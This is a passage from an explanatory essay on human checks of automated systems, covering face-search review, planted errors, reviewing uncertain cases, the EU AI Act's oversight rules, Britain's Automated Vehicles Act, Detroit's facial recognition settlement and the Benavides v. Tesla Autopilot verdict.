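In a face search, the operator can't choose a candidate before the software has produced the list, but she can write down the distinctive features of the face in the CCTV picture, such as a scar or the shape of an ear, before she looks at any candidates. The police can also hide the similarity scores and shuffle the list. In *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) moved prints up and down the lists that a search system produced for fingerprint examiners. Examiners were more likely to make a false identification near the top of a list, even when the right print was further down.

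Hiding the score discards useful information, because good software usually ranks the right person first. A police force could avoid most of that loss by recording the operator's rating and combining it with the score afterwards. This kind of averaging worked well when Phillips and colleagues tested it, though their test used faces that did not come from a database search.

### A second reviewer, and a different kind of evidence

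A second reviewer helps only if she works separately. In the flight simulations by Skitka and colleagues, people working in pairs missed as many failures as people working alone. A second reviewer who knows what the first one decided may also simply agree with him.

Even with two independent reviewers, the result depends on who can overrule the machine. Suppose the machine is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and each reviewer corrects half of its errors and wrongly overrules one correct output in twenty. If their mistakes are unrelated, this is what happens:

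| Who can overrule the machine | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| Either of two reviewers | 75 | 88 | 113 |
| Two reviewers, only if they agree | 25 | 2 | 77 |

Requiring the reviewers to agree gives the fewest errors overall. But with face matches, it lets 75 innocent people through to the investigators. Letting either reviewer reject a match cuts that to 25 but loses 88 real culprits. A force that thinks a wrongful arrest is much worse than a lost lead should choose the second rule. EU law applies that rule to some face matches by requiring two people to confirm them. The real differences between the rules would be smaller, because two people who look at the same blurred picture will share many of their mistakes.

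Evidence unrelated to faces doesn't have that problem. Suppose phone records would place one innocent person in a thousand near the shop at the right time. Of the 190 or so lookalikes in the earlier example of a database search, the records would place only 0.19 there on average. A third officer who compared the same photographs might not eliminate any of them.

Detroit's police accepted a rule of this kind in 2024, when the city settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, the man they had wrongly arrested over the stolen watches. They may no longer arrest someone based on a face match, or on a match followed by a photo line-up, without independent evidence. The rule makes investigations take longer, and some culprits will go free because no other evidence exists. But it would have helped Angela Lipps, whose bank records showed she was in Tennessee.

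### Planting errors on purpose

Airport X-ray systems can insert a picture of a gun or knife into the image of a real bag and tell the screener if she misses it. This makes threats appear more often than they otherwise would, which should counteract people's tendency to miss rare targets. It also lets supervisors measure how many of the inserted threats each screener catches, a measurement they would otherwise lack.

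In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) tested ways to stop people missing rare targets. Several failed. Short bursts of practice in which targets were common, with feedback on every answer, did help, and the benefit lasted into later periods when targets were rare. The practice made people readier to say that they saw a target, which also produces more false alarms. It didn't make them better at telling targets from harmless objects.

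When a system is rarely wrong, a few extra false alarms can cancel the benefit of planting errors for reviewers to catch. Suppose it makes ten errors in 1,000 cases, and its operator adds 90 cases with planted errors, so that about one case in eleven is wrong. If the baggage-search figures apply, the reviewer will miss 16% of the real errors instead of 30%, so she will catch one or two more. If she also becomes more suspicious and overrules two more of the 990 correct outputs, there is no net benefit.

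Police departments can also use planted errors to check whether officers review automated reports. Axon's Draft One drafts reports from body-camera audio, and departments can turn on a setting that inserts obvious errors, which officers must remove before submitting the report. This catches officers who haven't read the draft, but it doesn't show whether those who have would notice a plausible mistake, such as another person's words attributed to a witness. Testing that would require realistic errors, and any that officers missed could end up in court.

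Realistic tests of human checking are safer in face searches and remote assistance than on the road. A police force could run a search for a volunteer who isn't in the database and see whether the operator picks a lookalike. A robotaxi company could send its remote staff recordings of school buses for which the correct answers are known. Drivers would have to take such tests in a simulator, because placing a lorry on a motorway as a test would be dangerous.

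### Learning how past overrides turned out

Feedback can improve the checker's judgment. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Feedback Training for Facial Image Comparison*, found that people got better at matching faces when they learned after each pair whether they had been right. Daily practice hadn't helped the passport officers, perhaps because they lacked such feedback.

In real cases, though, the feedback is one-sided. News of one violent crime by a released defendant led the weaker bail judges to jail more low-risk people. A better report would show a judge all her overrides for the year, next to those of colleagues with similar cases.

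Police forces could follow up a random sample of rejected matches as well as accepted ones. Companies that test cars could simulate what the software would have done without a takeover and show safety drivers the result. Both take staff time, and the simulation's accuracy depends on its assumptions about how other people on the road would behave.

### Time and authority to disagree

A reviewer needs enough time to look at the evidence. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran workshops where people with expertise in computer science or psychology had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as concentrating on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops didn't measure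 whether these approaches caught more errors.

The person also needs to be able to disagree without extra work or a penalty. If an officer can accept a match with one click but has to write a page to reject it, he will probably accept more matches. Managers can make both choices equally easy, or ask for a written reason in both cases. They should also avoid judging reviewers by speed alone.

Giving people more authority to override a machine doesn't always make their checking more effective. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) showed in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly. Capping the size of adjustments limits the harm from a bad override but also prevents a large correction when the machine is badly wrong.

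### Reviewing only the uncertain cases

Checking fewer cases can leave fewer errors. Return to the machine that is wrong in ten cases out of 1,000, and the reviewer who corrects half of its errors and wrongly overrules one correct output in twenty. By the earlier formula, she leaves 54.5 errors if she reviews everything. Now suppose the machine marks 50 cases as uncertain, and these contain eight of its ten errors:

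- She corrects four of the eight errors and misses four.
- She wrongly overrules about two of the 42 correct outputs.
- The other 950 cases still contain two errors, which nobody reviews.

That leaves about eight errors, slightly fewer than the machine makes alone, with a twentieth of the work of full review. Nearly all of the improvement over full review comes from the 950 outputs the reviewer no longer checks, because she would have introduced errors into some of them. She may also do better than these figures suggest, because she now finds an error in about one case in six, which gives her a reason to keep looking.

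The method works only if enough of the machine's errors are among the 50 uncertain cases. If only one of the ten errors is among them, the reviewer corrects half an error on average and adds about two and a half, which raises the total from ten errors to about 12. She reduces the total only if the uncertain cases contain at least five of the ten errors.

Automated systems make some of their worst errors with high confidence. In a face search, innocent people who look like the suspect get high scores, so a rule that sends only low scores to a human would miss these false matches. Uber's car in Tempe didn't alert its operator while there was still time to act, and a driverless car that misclassifies a school bus as an ordinary bus won't refer the case to remote staff.

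Checking a random sample of the confident cases can reveal this problem, but slowly. In the example, a sample of 50 from the 950 confident cases would contain an error only about one time in ten. The organisation would have to collect results for months, or deliberately test the kinds of cases in which a confident error would be worst.

### Explanations that don't help

Showing reviewers why a machine reached an answer has often failed to help them spot bad reasoning. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference in how well human–AI pairs did with and without explanations. Explanations also made no difference to the Dutch police officers' trust in a mock system.

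Most explanations describe how the machine got its answer, which doesn't tell the reviewer whether the answer is true. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps only if it lets a person check the answer. For example, if a number-plate reader shows the officer the photograph of the plate next to the make and colour of the stolen vehicle, she can see at once that the grey truck on the list isn't the burgundy Lexus in front of her. A coloured map of the parts of a face that influenced the software doesn't allow this kind of check.

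## What does the law require of the human, and who is blamed when the check fails?

The main rules require a person to be able to overrule the machine, but they seldom require anyone to show that people do this well. When the human check fails, the person closest to the machine tends to get much of the blame, although in 2025 a Florida jury made a carmaker pay damages too.

### What the EU's AI Act asks for

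The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include remote biometric identification, which covers both live and retrospective facial recognition. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the text as it stood in July 2026, requires suppliers to design such systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
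- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- bring the system to a safe stop

Article 14 requires "effective" oversight but does not set a minimum share of errors that people must catch or a limit on how many correct outputs they may reject. Awareness of automation bias is also only a modest safeguard, since training people about it did not reduce missed events in the experiment by Skitka and colleagues.

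The Act also bars anyone from acting on a remote biometric identification match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. In the earlier illustration with two independent reviewers, letting either one reject a match halved the number of wrong matches that got through. But the Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the system's operator to be one of the two, and suggests that an automatic log of both confirmations could be enough. Such a log wouldn't show whether the second person looked at the faces before learning the first one's decision.

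The two-person rule also has an exception for police, migration, border and asylum authorities where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so officers who can arrest someone based on a match may not have to follow it.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems like these and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cars are largely outside Article 14, because the EU regulates them through vehicle-approval rules such as UN Regulation 157.

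### Who answers for the driving in Britain

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* assigns responsibility according to whether a person has to watch the road. A car counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it to step in immediately. A Level 2 car can't pass this test, however good its software, so its driver remains responsible for the driving.

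If a car does pass, the person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge" while the system drives. Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain* compares this with Level 3. If the car runs a red light while the user-in-charge is reading her email, she has committed no offence under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. She must still be sober and licensed, because her immunity covers only the way the car drives.

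The user loses her immunity if the car signals her to take over and she hasn't done so by the deadline. Even then, she keeps it for anything that happens because the car failed to deal safely with an unresponsive user, as it is required to. If she takes over after the car has got into a hopeless position, she is liable only if her driving falls below what one could expect of a careful and competent driver in those circumstances. This standard is sensible because even a good driver may steer unsteadily for a while after taking over.

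A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", has general responsibility for making sure the car continues to pass the test. The government can suspend the car's authorisation if the car commits a traffic infraction. For cars with no user-in-charge, the government can license an operator with general responsibility for detecting and dealing with problems during the journey. If a remote worker in Britain gave a car a wrong answer about a school bus, the licensed operator would hold that duty.

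To claim the immunity in a criminal case, the defendant has to prove that the system was driving and that the deadline for taking over hadn't passed. She will probably need the car's data to do it.

Most of the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 isn't in force yet. Full implementation is expected in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect first, in May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*. Parliament still has to approve the principles that define "safe". A further consultation on the wider rules should begin around the turn of the year, according to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*.

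The Act does little for the Level 2 driver, who arguably has the hardest job, except restrict what companies may tell her. The Department for Transport's *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* (2026) reserves words such as "self-driving" and "driverless" for authorised vehicles, on the grounds that misleading marketing can make drivers stop paying attention. "Autopilot" isn't on the list, but a separate offence covers any marketing likely to convince people that an unauthorised car can drive itself.

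### When a match isn't enough for an arrest

Some rules for police limit what officers may do with the result of the human check, without changing the check itself. Detroit's 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, as Eurasia Review describes it, is the most demanding of these rules. Detectives may not put somebody in a photo line-up solely because facial recognition software suggested him. To seek a warrant, they must document reliable evidence that doesn't depend on the match, and a supervisor must review it.

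Under Western Australia's policy for live cameras, an alert alone gives an officer no grounds to arrest anyone or use other police powers. This rule is weaker than Detroit's, because an officer who compares the two pictures and agrees with the software already has something besides the alert. Detroit requires more than a person and a machine agreeing about the same face.

The difference is partly reasonable, because the two rules deal with different questions. If a court has already issued a warrant for a man, the officer only needs to establish that she has found him. Detroit's rule is for cases where the software supplied the suspect. But neither rule would protect somebody wrongly placed on a watchlist after a database search, unless the police had to find independent evidence before adding him.

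The main strength of Detroit's rule is that it works even if detectives are bad at comparing faces. But it depends on the detective and the supervisor recognising what counts as independent evidence. A detective who thinks more photographs of the same woman corroborate the match, as the one in Fargo apparently did, could follow the procedure and still get it wrong.

Under a related rule in the EU's AI Act, where police are allowed to use live facial recognition in public places, they may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on its output. Britain has no statute written specifically for police facial recognition, so for now police policy mostly determines what an officer must do after a match. The Home Office has consulted on a new framework, and in October 2026 it asked its scientific ethics committee to examine how police are implementing the technology.

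### Can a duty to check make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green argues that rules like Article 14 can do harm. He surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on government algorithms. The EU's data protection law, for example, restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Canada requires a human to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems, and Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of important decisions that involve facial recognition.

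Green first objects that most research suggests people can't reliably do what such policies require. His second objection, which follows from the first, is that an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm it would otherwise have had to fix or abandon if everyone assumes a person will catch the errors. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to check it.

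The second problem has since arisen in British policing. The police lead for the national database defended a lower threshold for face searches, which gave more biased results, partly by citing the human safeguards. Forces later couldn't show inspectors that a trained officer had reviewed every result.

Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, the agency would have to justify the choice in writing, with evidence that the algorithm improves people's decisions and that the proposed human check works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without approval. Adding a human check wouldn't make an algorithm acceptable if it violated fundamental rights or was untrustworthy.

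His first objection seems too sweeping for some tasks. Forensic face examiners and the call screeners in Allegheny County did their tasks well, but they had special training or extra information, and many of the policies require neither.

A harder problem is that the burden of proof falls only on the new tool. Officers in Greater Manchester never had to prove that they could grade domestic-abuse risk, and they turned out to be poor at it. If an agency can't produce the evidence Green wants, people who judge badly may carry on unaided. Agencies can get such evidence, though, from randomised trials like the one in Wisconsin. That trial found no measurable improvement in the judge's accuracy, which under Green's test would be a good reason for the county not to adopt the risk score.

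### Nine reasons to have a person there

Crootof and colleagues trace many bad rules to what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers add a person to an automated system because people handle unusual cases well and software handles them badly. This assumes that people and machines keep their strengths when they work together, but a good driver can be bad at supervising a car that steers itself.

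They want regulators to set rules for the whole arrangement, including the screens, the handovers, the training and the workload. Their models are railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. A first step is to decide what the person is for. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles, which can overlap:

| Role | What the person is there to do | Example from driving or policing |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Improve the result | An officer dismisses a false face alert |
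| Resilience | Take over or shut down in a breakdown | A driver brakes when a sensor fails |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | A judge explains why she refused bail |
| Dignitary | Make sure people aren't treated as mere data | An officer listens to a suspect before arresting him |
| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | A named supervisor approves a warrant request |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risk | A reviewer whose decisions nobody acts on |
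| Friction | Slow the process down | A detective must wait for a second opinion |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job | A lorry driver stays in a self-driving cab |
| Interface | Help people use the system | Remote staff talk to a robotaxi passenger |

Error rates measure the corrective role but are a poor measure of most of the others. So even if a judge is less accurate than a risk score, one can argue that a defendant is owed a hearing by someone who can change her mind and explain her reasoning. Green partly agrees, citing the argument that justice in individual cases requires human judgment when a decision involves ethics and context, but he doubts that a general right to a human decision would be wise.

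This is a good reply to anyone who would remove people from decisions for the sake of accuracy alone, but it doesn't support the kind of human check that many organisations have. A reviewer with 15 seconds per case can't listen to anybody. If she approves whatever appears on the screen, any reasons she gives afterwards are for a decision she didn't really make. Dignity and accountability also don't cancel the harm done by bad overrides. If a judge jails a defendant against correct advice to release him, the defendant may not feel that having a human decide was worth it.

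Some of these roles don't require the person to control every decision. A police force could let its software discard the weakest face matches and still have an officer hear the suspect's side before any arrest. That conversation would respect the suspect's dignity and might reveal an alibi.

### The nearest person takes the blame

Elish (2019), an anthropologist, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, its human operator can absorb the moral and legal blame, even if the operator had little control over what happened. The operator then protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by collapsing in a crash.

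One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. The pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the plane. They made errors, but "pilot error" is an incomplete explanation because automation had prepared them so poorly for the few minutes when they had to take over.

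A person is a crumple zone only if she takes the blame and had less control than that blame implies. The Tempe case fits only partly. Prosecutors charged the safety driver and not Uber, despite the company's failings, but she probably could have prevented the crash or made it less severe by watching the road.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home through Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

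McGee's own conduct was bad. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that he was using Autopilot on a kind of road that Tesla's instructions warned against, and had manually accelerated to well above the 45 mph limit. Over three months, he had ignored so many warnings that the car locked him out of Autopilot 23 times, including once on that drive. Each lockout lasted only until he put the car in park and back into drive.

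The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on such roads, used a camera to check that drivers were watching, and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* reports that the software had detected the stop sign and the parked SUV. McGee testified, "I trusted the technology too much," according to Michigan Public's *A jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* (2025).

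In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $42.6 million. McGee wouldn't pay his share because he was not a defendant, Reuters (2025) reported. He had already settled with the victims, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing its total to about $243 million.

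The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) supports Tesla, arguing that McGee overrode every safety feature, that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that extra braking for things that aren't there could cause collisions. It also warns that such verdicts will discourage carmakers from adding safety technology. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

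The Chamber is right that the proposed features weren't standard in 2019, but its claim is open to question because Cadillac had been selling a system with a driver-facing camera and a restriction to mapped motorways since 2017. Nobody can establish how McGee would have behaved without Autopilot. Locking him out of it might have saved a life if he reached for the phone because he thought the car would brake, but it would have changed nothing if he would have reached for the phone anyway.

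The size of the award is a separate dispute. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to overturn the verdict, or at least cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation. If the cap is based only on Tesla's share of the compensation, the company would owe about $170 million in total. If it is based on the full $129 million, the cap would be $387 million and the award would stand. The appeal was still open on 9 November 2026, when *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported that Tesla was urging the court to throw out the verdict.

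The case is partly a counterexample to Elish's argument. McGee got most of the blame, but he had plenty of control, and Tesla still has to pay unless it wins its appeal. The case may also be unusual, since the jury cleared Tesla in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, where the driver had been drinking. The victims in Key Largo were bystanders who had never agreed to supervise Autopilot, which probably made it harder to clear Tesla just because the driver was at fault.

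Elish's argument explains the years before the verdict better. McGee admitted his part from the beginning, while Tesla held much of the evidence about the car's part. Tesla told the victims' lawyers that certain crash data didn't exist, until an expert recovered it. The company called this an honest mistake, but in October 2025 the judge sanctioned it for "willful" violations. Without such data, a driver's confession can easily look like a complete explanation.

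### What police forces have paid and admitted

Elish's argument applies less well to mistaken face matches, because the suspect usually suffers most, not the officer who made the check. The city of Detroit paid Robert Williams $300,000 as part of the settlement that changed its rules. Little is public about what other police forces have paid.

Police forces have admitted few mistakes, and what they admit depends on which step they count as the mistake. For example, the Met says that no false alert from its live cameras has led to an arrest, but this leaves out anyone the police wrongly put on a watchlist.

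Thames Valley Police stresses that its officers compared the pictures themselves, which makes the arrest of Alvi Choudhury look like an error of human eyesight. This draws attention away from the software that picked him out, and from whoever decided that a glance at two photographs was enough to arrest him.
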